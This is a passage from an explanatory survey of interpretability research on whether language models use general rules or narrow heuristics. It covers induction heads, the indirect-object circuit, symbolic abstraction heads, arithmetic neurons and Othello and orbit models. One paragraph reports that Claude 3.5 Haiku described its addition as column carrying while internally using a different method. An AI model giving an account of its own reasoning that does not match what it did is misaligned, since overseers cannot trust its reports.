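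Small transformers trained on an abstract version of these examples always followed the rule. When the examples appeared only in the prompt, similar transformers split their answers evenly, as exemplar comparison predicts. A language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based even with examples in the prompt, while one with 1 billion was almost purely exemplar-based. Chan and colleagues also made a small transformer follow rules from the prompt by training it on problems that required doing so, so the tendency depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

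A single unit can pass this test. Suppose it should output −1 for "dax" and +1 for "wif". Weights of −1 for circles, +1 for squares and 0 for both colours fit all three examples, and they have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that do. A preference for small weights is therefore enough to produce the rule-based answer. Passing the test shows that a network's answers conform to a rule about shape, while the flip rate is evidence about its internal state.

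The contrast between weights and prompts doesn't hold for every kind of generalisation either. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about fictional celebrities, such as which film a named person had directed, and asked for the name given the film. The model almost never chose the right name after further training on the facts, but almost always did when the same facts were in its prompt. A large pretrained model can thus use facts more flexibly from its prompt than from its weights.

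### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers can constrain the network instead of changing the data. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

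One circuit selects a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. It has only 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections. One signal detects any opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal.

Another circuit, which is short and readable, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It only approximates counting brackets, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list should dilute this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with a single bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

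At a fixed total size, sparser models were easier to interpret but predicted text less well, and they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone will build a frontier model in this way. They also chose the circuits they examined by hand for their apparent simplicity, and the search for small circuits may make the method look better than it is. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size, but the same kind of search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's.

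Circuit size can also change while the rule stays the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. In some runs, they gave every neuron in a layer a training signal of equal strength. This raised the number of neurons effectively in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the networks still added by the same trigonometric procedure. Accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. A network that spreads its computation over nearly every neuron may therefore follow as short a rule as one with sparse weights, though sparse weights make the mechanism easier to read.

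### Changing what a language model learns from text

Researchers have also run a few such experiments on natural text, mostly about induction heads. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text and varied how often pairs of tokens recurred. More repetition produced stronger induction heads. None formed when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, or when the model saw no more than 16 tokens at a time.

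Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the reward for copying without changing the training text. While training a billion-parameter model, they ignored its errors on any token that completed a repeated pair, nearly a third of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A third model, for which they ignored errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, scored 93.5%. The drop in copying therefore came from which tokens they ignored, not how many.

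Although the altered training removed the pressure to learn one rule-like mechanism, the model still learned to infer other relations from examples. On tasks such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where the answer isn't in the prompt, it averaged 19.5% at the end of training, compared with 20.6% for the normal model.

Şahin and colleagues could do this because copying leaves an obvious pattern in text, so a program can find every token that copying would predict correctly. Abstract roles like A and B leave no such pattern. In natural text, a sentence that fits a general rule usually also fits many narrower patterns in its particular words, and nobody can say in advance how much of the training favours each. Li and Webb leave open how the slow change from statistical to symbolic solutions would proceed in a large model trained on such a mixture, where some rules might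 replace the shortcuts early and others might never do so.

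## Rule-like mechanisms in pretrained language models

Researchers have also intervened on models trained on ordinary text and found several mechanisms that apply one operation to almost any words. The simplest is the induction head, which produces the "Aunt Sally" prediction.

### Induction heads

An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a model is given the unrelated tokens "lamp tree cup lamp" and has to predict the next one.

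| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | lamp | tree | cup | lamp |
| Information added by the earlier head | – | follows "lamp" | follows "tree" | follows "cup" |

At position 4, the induction head attends to position 2 because that position follows "lamp". It copies the token there, "tree", and raises that token's score as the next word. The procedure would be the same if "salt" replaced "lamp" in both places.

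Tracing these steps through the weights of a large model is difficult, so Olsson's group identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score. Because the sequences are random, the model can't have memorised them.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided causal evidence from pretrained models predicting artificial sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion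 parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that blocking only the heads' characteristic attention pattern did about as much damage as removing them. This suggests that the models rely on the heads' matching operation rather than some other function of the same heads.

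However, induction heads are only part of in-context learning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes other heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and also help translate words. With the token-level induction heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The rule an induction head implements is therefore narrow, but the head is still a good example of an instantiated rule because one mechanism handles any pair of tokens.

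### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a longer procedure in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It scored the correct name higher than the other name on 99.3% of sentences like this.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, removing any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang's group identified 26 attention heads that together seem to do this.

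| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Detect the same repetition by the method described above |
| Inhibition heads | The end of the prompt | Use this information to turn later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | The end of the prompt | Attend to the remaining name and copy it |

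The inhibition heads receive mostly positional information. Wang's group replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their output on other sentences. The replacement had almost no effect when the repeated name was different but in the same position, whereas changing the position information sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name. The state carrying this information therefore works as a pointer to a place in the sentence, whichever name is there, which makes it a good candidate for a causal common factor in Davies's sense.

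To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explained, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average. The isolated circuit kept 87% of the score gap between the two names. But a simpler circuit, without several of the 26 heads, did about as well on this measure. Other tests exposed gaps in the explanation. When the researchers removed all the name-mover heads, the score gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model very differently. The 87% figure also doesn't cover the MLP layers, which the researchers left in place and did not explain.

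The procedure should fail if both names appear twice, as when an extra sentence about Mary comes just before "John gave a drink to". Wang's group found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of such passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. Adding an extra "John" instead caused no such problem. The procedure therefore correctly pointed to a weakness in the model, but it couldn't explain why the model still preferred the right name on most of the altered passages.

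Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each number below is the average gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect names.

| Prompt | Full model | Isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

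The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts where it should have failed. Nainani's group traced this to the method used to isolate the circuit, which kept the connections that detect the repetition of "John" but replaced the corresponding connections for other words with averages. The isolated circuit couldn't detect that "Mary" was repeated too, so it always suppressed "John". In the full model, one of the inhibition heads divided its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

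When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits that handle the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with some additional connections. The heads therefore have fairly general functions that the model reuses. "Remove any repeated name" describes their combined effect well only for the original kind of sentence.

### Three stages for abstract patterns

The most ambitious evidence for rules comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1 70B random tokens arranged in the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later used in their training experiments. After two complete examples, the model finished the third correctly 95% of the time.

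Suppose the examples are "fox cup fox" and "lid map lid", followed by "hat pen". On Yang's account, the model reaches "hat" in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads act at the third token of each example. They find its earlier copy and carry over the copy's place in the example instead of the word itself, so "fox" and "lid" both receive the label A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads act at the end of the prompt. They look back at the third token of each complete example and predict that the next label is A.
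3. In late layers, retrieval heads use the label A to find "hat" in the unfinished example and copy it.

To test this account, Yang's group needed to separate a label from a word. They used pairs of prompts like these.

| Complete examples | Unfinished example | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox cup fox, lid map lid | hat pen | ABA | hat |
| cup fox fox, map lid lid | pen hat | ABB | hat |

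Each example ends in the same word in both prompts, and the correct answer is also the same. If a head's output at "fox" represents only the word, moving it from the second prompt to the first should change nothing. If it represents the label, the model should now treat the first prompt as ABB and favour "pen". Heads in early layers had this effect at the third tokens, and heads in middle layers had it at the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped "hat" and "pen" in the unfinished example. Patching certain late heads then moved the answer towards the other word.

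The interventions therefore moved the model towards the specific wrong answers that the account predicts. The results of removing heads were also consistent with the account. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas removing other heads had a similar effect only when almost all of them were gone.

The heads' attention patterns also matched the account's predictions. For instance, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. The symbolic induction heads were mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads, since the scores that identify the two types had a correlation of only 0.11.

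Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three types of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed only weak evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Li and Webb's small models had the same design as GPT-2 and did develop these heads, so the design doesn't prevent them. However, those small models applied the rule by rotating the residual stream instead of using the other two stages.

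Llama-3.1 70B also showed the three stages on two harder tasks. One involved changing letter strings, such as "i j k" to "i j l", and the other involved synonyms and antonyms, where "idle" could complete either "lazy" or "energetic", depending on the examples. The scores of the symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.54 between ABA and ABB, but −0.63 between synonyms and antonyms, so the heads that mattered most for one of those two relations tended to matter least for the other. The model seems to go through the same stages with different components for different relations, rather than use one general reasoning mechanism.

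### Whether the labels are symbols

In a computer program, a variable works the same way whatever value it holds. The labels A and B in Llama come close to this. Yang's group trained a simple decoder to tell A from B using the heads' outputs on one set of tokens, and it was about 98% accurate on entirely different tokens.

The same outputs also contained some information about the particular words. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements only an approximate version of their three stages. In the final version, they leave the question open and note that human reasoning also depends partly on content.

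A state can work as a symbol even if it carries traces of particular words, as long as later layers ignore those traces. A decoder can show that the label is available, but not that later layers ignore the rest. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested this more directly by inserting the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. In Llama-3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on ABA prompts from about 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts had any words in common. In Gemma 2-2B, outputs from prompts with different words had 69% of the effect of outputs from prompts with the same words, and in Qwen 3-4B they had 52%. By this test, Llama's labels are very close to symbols, while those in the other two models still depend partly on particular words.

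This mechanism is closely related to function vectors. A function vector is the average output of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task, and adding it to a new prompt can make a model do the task without examples. Yang's group found that the heads that produce function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads. When Wessel gave Gemma two tokens and no examples, it almost never continued with the first one. Adding the function vector for ABA raised this to 86%, but only 13% remained when the retrieval heads were removed. The vector therefore appears to specify which label comes next, while the retrieval heads find the word. However, Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, so this result may exaggerate how well the vector substitutes for the model's normal signal.

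Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, are more cautious about symbols, although Taylor Webb is an author of both papers. They distinguish the abstract problem a system solves from the process it uses. Grammar, logic and computer code are symbolic systems, and language models learn from text that such systems helped to produce. Symbols can therefore explain what a model has to compute even if its internal process only approximates them. Griffiths and colleagues also argue that fluent, flexible behaviour is no longer good evidence for a symbolic process, since neural networks now show it too.

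That argument doesn't apply to the interventions on Llama, which provide evidence about the process itself. Griffiths and colleagues call for more work of this kind and for a better account of when one system implements another. They expect the answer to be somewhere between full symbolic machinery and none. Wessel's comparison offers a way to place individual models on that scale for ABA patterns.

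### Rules written in the prompt

The weights implement all the rules described so far, none of which is written out as text. A user can also write a rule in the prompt, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". This rule is explicit in the context because it is stored as text that the model can access. The mechanism that applies it, which Smolensky would have called the rule interpreter, may still be only instantiated in the weights.

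Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied how three models apply this rule. They took a prompt whose number was above 5, so the answer was "dog", and replaced the activation at the last token with one from another prompt. Some of the other prompts reversed the rule, with "cat" for numbers above 5. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B.

| Rule in the other prompt | Its number | Its answer | Answer after patching layers 20–22 | Answer after patching layer 23 |
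|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 or below | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed | Above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed | 5 or below | dog | cat | dog |

In layers 20–22, the patched activation represented whether the condition was true, and the model's later layers applied the original rule to it, so an activation from a prompt whose answer was "dog" could change the answer to "cat". From layer 23, the activation carried the answer word itself. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested three models in six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met their strict standard for a separate state representing the condition. They also found such states for other conditions, including whether a word begins with a vowel.

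Thavarasa and Sukumar did not find an equally general mechanism for choosing the answer. In every model, they could train an intervention that switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly, but it almost never worked on another pair, "fox" and "owl". If they hadn't tested the second pair, they would have reported a general mechanism for "then" and "otherwise" that their evidence didn't support. A mechanism of another form could still exist. The prompts contained eight worked examples as well as the written rule, so the experiment can't show how much the models relied on the written rule.

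A model can have a correct rule in its prompt without having a mechanism that applies it to inputs of every length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a list were positive. The prompt told it to assume that they were, go through the list from left to right and change its answer if it found a counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. This model is now old, and stronger models may manage much longer lists.

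Models can also fail to connect several stated rules. In an example from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a fox starts with seven imaginary objects called ashen frosts. Entering a garden makes the fox starve, starving makes it lose three other objects, and it loses two ashen frosts for each of those losses. The fox should end up with one ashen frost, but the model used only the first rule and answered seven.

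A model can reduce this problem by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written "the fox has lost three objects", the next step can start from that sentence, and a long chain becomes a series of short ones. These explicit steps don't necessarily describe how the model produces its answers. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a model had to infer rules from examples and state them. For the harder rules, which required first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), none of its final statements was equivalent to the true rule. It tended to string together features of earlier examples, which sometimes gave a good approximation. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models invented grammatical rules and found that a model seemed to carry out the same rule differently from one run to the next, but consistently within each run. A correct statement of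 the rule therefore doesn't show which procedure the model is using.

### How researchers choose their tasks

Most of this evidence comes from tasks on which a rule would be easy to find. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification partly because the task "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single token, the sentences follow controlled templates and there are earlier findings for comparison. These are sensible reasons for choosing a first task, but they make the results a poor basis for estimating how often language models use rules.

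The choice of prompts also limits the evidence. Yang's group located the heads using only prompts that the model had answered correctly, and Thavarasa and Sukumar discarded any item if a model got any of its four prompts wrong. Yang's group found that the labels were less distinct when the model made errors. Random tokens remove word associations that a model could otherwise use, which helps researchers isolate a rule if there is one. But tests with random tokens can't show how much the rule contributes in ordinary text, where the model can also use associations.

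The best-supported mechanisms also end by copying a word from the prompt. "Tree", "Mary" and "hat" are all in the prompt already, so the model only has to find the right one. The letter-string task is a partial exception, because Yang and colleagues found that MLP layers seem to change the letter after the retrieval heads have found it. A rule for locating a word can be short even if the computation that transforms it is long. Arithmetic depends more on that computation, since the answer to a sum is usually a number that isn't in the prompt.

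## Heuristics in pretrained language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do addition with what they call a bag of heuristics, rather than a short general rule. The bag is a large collection of narrow, partly overlapping regularities whose combined effects give the answer. Addition would be an obvious place to find a short rule if language models learned one wherever a good one exists, because the method most children learn, adding in columns and carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches ten, works for any two numbers.

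### Neurons that narrow down a sum

Nikankin's group studied the pretrained models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without fine-tuning them on arithmetic. Each prompt contained two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, as in "226 − 68 =". All four models encode each of these numbers as a single token, so they never receive its digits separately.

To find the circuit, the researchers took prompts that the model had answered correctly and replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how far the probabilities moved from the original answer, such as 158, towards the unrelated prompt's answer, 38. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers produced the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, while multiplication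 needed 20. When the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, it kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the correct answer's score relative to the highest score.

The study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small had left the MLP layers unexplained, but here those layers contributed most to the answers, so Nikankin's group examined their neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer the prompts, which makes about 3,200 neurons for each operation across 16 layers. The group labeled a neuron if at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly met one of these conditions.

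| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers or the answer contains certain digits | The answer has a 6 in the tens place |
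| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results | The answer belongs to a small set (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

These labels fitted 91% of the neurons. The sum 142 + 122 = 264 shows how such neurons could pick out an answer together. In the last layer of Llama3-8B, one neuron responds to answers from 240 to 270 and another to answers with a 6 in the tens place. Suppose that two more neurons, invented for this example, respond to even answers and to answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. If each neuron adds one vote to every number that fits its condition, only 264 gets all four votes.

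| Possible answer | 240 to 270 | 6 in the tens place | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | Even | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 269 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 262 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 254 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 164 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 264 gets votes from all four neurons, although each neuron also votes for dozens of wrong answers. In the real model, the votes are unequal. The range neuron gives its highest scores to the numbers from 250 to 259, so on this sum it scores wrong answers above 264, and other neurons have to outweigh it.

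Two ablation experiments tested this account. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the label fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other prompts. The remaining neurons could often still produce the right answer, as one would expect if many heuristics overlap. In the second, the researchers removed neurons with any of the labels that a particular prompt fitted. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with other labels. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons from each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

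Pythia's developers had saved copies of the model during training, so Nikankin's group could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They found no sign of one. The heuristics already accounted for most of the accuracy in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, and the final set built up gradually from there, unlike in grokking.

This range contains 301 × 301 = 90,601 possible additions, or about 28 for each of the 3,200 neurons. The bag is therefore much shorter than a table of sums but much longer than the rule for adding in columns. It is also less reliable than that rule. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right and 84% of multiplications. The prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. A researcher could not have predicted these errors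 from the list of labels alone.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of Nikankin's main model. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

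In all three models, the activation for a number combines a position along a line with positions on four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point on the circle with period 10, while the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a generalised helix. It needs only nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle.

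To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then patched in an activation for the right one. The real activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. An artificial activation built from the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, while one built from a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model then adds by the clock procedure, which Nanda's group had found in a small network trained on modular addition. Attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The evidence for the helices is stronger than the evidence for the step that combines them. They suspect that the model uses a trigonometric identity, but they could not isolate that computation, and they accept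 that the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses at once. The helix also describes some operations less well, and for multiplying a number by 1.5 it did worse than a generic compression of the activations to the same size.

### Heuristics and waves in the same neurons

Much of this disagreement comes from describing the same neurons in different ways. If a neuron's activation follows a wave of period 5 in the sum, it peaks whenever the sum leaves a particular remainder when divided by 5, so Nikankin's method could label it a remainder neuron. If the period is 10, the activation depends on the sum's last digit, which fits a digit pattern. If the period is very long, the activation rises and falls once over the numbers tested, so the neuron appears to respond to a range.

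The two accounts still differ on how the neurons are organized. If the heuristics are unrelated, finding some of them does little to predict the rest. If they are parts of a few waves, the neurons should fall into groups by period, and each group should compute its own part of every sum.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. It identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the neurons there, whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Removing all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%.

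Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, illustrates the method with 6 + 8. On the circle with period 5, the numbers become 1 and 3, which add to 4. On the circle with period 10, 6 + 8 wraps around to 4. On the circle with period 2, both numbers are 0, so the sum is even. These results fit 4, 14 and 24, so the circles with larger periods have to distinguish between them. No single neuron in a group gives the right position on the circle, but the group's combined output does.

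The same neurons also add when the question isn't about numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, computes 14 and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and Haklay's group patched the state from this question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. In over 60% of cases, it gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and the patch never made it answer with a month. Questions about weekdays and hours gave similar results. A single state that carries the sum across all these tasks is a good candidate for a causal common factor in Davies's sense, and there would be no reason to expect one if the model used a bag of unrelated heuristics.

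The conversion back to months is much less general, although its rule is no harder to state than the rule for addition (subtract 12 until the result is a month). Feucht and colleagues found that the model had computed the correct sum in 63% of their interventions on month questions it had answered incorrectly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, where no subtraction is needed, but only 36.3% correctly overall when sums go up to 96.

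The case for a shared addition mechanism has gaps too. Feucht and Haklay's group had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their normal size before moving the model's state around them changed its answers, so other parts of the model probably contribute to the sum. They also studied only one model in detail. Still, the neurons involved in addition seem to be organised much like those in networks trained on modular arithmetic. Nobody has shown a comparable organisation for multiplication and division, so the bag of heuristics remains the better description of those operations.

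### Two paths to 95

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes another division of labour in Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model uses two paths to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, while the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

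Neither the path that estimates the answer nor the path that finds its last digit is enough alone, but together they can give the exact answer. Consecutive numbers that end in 5, for example, are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one candidate, and the model never needs to carry. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the answer would be wrong by ten or more but would still end in the right digit. The method can be written as a short procedure, although it isn't the one children learn.

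The path for the last digit depends on something like a memorised addition table for single digits. Anthropic's researchers found that the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts without a written sum. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the model predicted their sum, 1995, as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Each entry in the table covers only one kind of sum, but the model uses it in a wide range of contexts.

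When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It presumably learned this answer from text in which people explain their sums. The model can therefore state the column rule while using a different method. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what they show may not reflect the underlying model.

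Carrying is harder to avoid when a model writes a long answer from left to right in several tokens, because it has to allow for carries from digits it hasn't added yet. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models deal with this by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, the first digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and a model that looks one digit ahead can't tell whether the units carry. The heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are more, because the carries become more complicated.

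### Comparing lengths and weights

Heuristics can also replace a rule that takes only one line. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave seven Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The exact method is to convert both quantities to the same unit. With base-10 logarithms, the comparison becomes

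(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units, in metres. The total is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close to zero. A model that converted units imprecisely would also make most of its mistakes on close comparisons, so this pattern doesn't rule out conversion.

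To tell the explanations apart, Sasaki's group fitted simple formulas to the strength of each model's preference for one quantity over the other. The table shows how much of the variation three of these formulas explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total | 69% | 2% |
| Whether each length, in a common unit, passes various thresholds | 71% | 3% |
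| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The last formula gives the same result for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, because in both cases the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. But 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm and shorter than 130 cm, so a model that used only these two cues would get one of the comparisons wrong. Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the models' activations, and changing the parts that represented these two cues shifted the answers more effectively than changing the parts that the rival explanations identified.

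The results count only against the view that the models rely solely on converting quantities to a common unit. A model may use both heuristics and exact computation, with the cues doing the most harm when the two quantities are close. The exact total explains 69% of the variation over all comparisons, although part of that must come from easy cases, where the cues and the exact method agree.

### Othello boards and planetary orbits

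Researchers have found similar patterns outside arithmetic, in transformers trained on a single kind of sequence instead of ordinary text. Some studies train a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that the new disc traps. The transformer gets no other input and learns to predict which moves are legal. To do this perfectly, it has to distinguish positions that allow different moves, and the most natural way to do that is to keep track of the board.

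Researchers can read the state of the board from an Othello network's activations with a simple probe, a small model trained to decode them. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the results depend on whether the probe labels the discs by colour or relative to whose turn it is. But finding the board in the activations doesn't show how the network computes it. The network could apply one general rule for flipping discs, or thousands of small rules about particular squares and moves. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues concluded that an Othello network uses many heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues, who cite this work, point out that heuristics can be enough for a board game, but no heuristic is likely to cover every possible sum.

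Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what such networks had learned by giving them new tasks. They assigned a random yes or no to each board position, trained the networks further on a few examples, and looked at how they answered for other games. A network that organised games by board position should give the same answer for any two games that led to the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. Instead, the networks tended to group games by which moves were legal next, a natural result given that they were originally trained only to predict legal moves.

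In their main experiment, Vafa's group simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The group then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor. When the group used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, the result was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that even a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens failed to learn the forces, and that the cause was still unclear.

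In the force test, the overall size of the force is hard to infer from the trajectories. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. This doesn't explain errors in the direction of the force or in how it weakens with distance.

It is less clear what the failure implies about the original predictions. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from the rule that they are ellipses with the sun at one focus, long before Newton explained them by gravity. A network could likewise follow a short rule about ellipses and still fail every test about forces. Vafa and colleagues showed that their transformer did not carry over one particular rule to new tasks. They describe it as having piecemeal heuristics, but the inconsistent formulas come from force predictions it made after further training, so the formulas are weaker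 evidence about how it had predicted positions.

### The argument from exceptions

All the models in these studies are small or old by current standards. Frontier models now produce computer-checked proofs of new theorems, which rough cues about the size of numbers could hardly explain. However, we can't tell from a proof how the model found it, because a proof checker only confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. A model could reach the same proof by applying general rules of inference, or by using an enormous stock of heuristics about which steps tend to help and discarding the attempts that fail.

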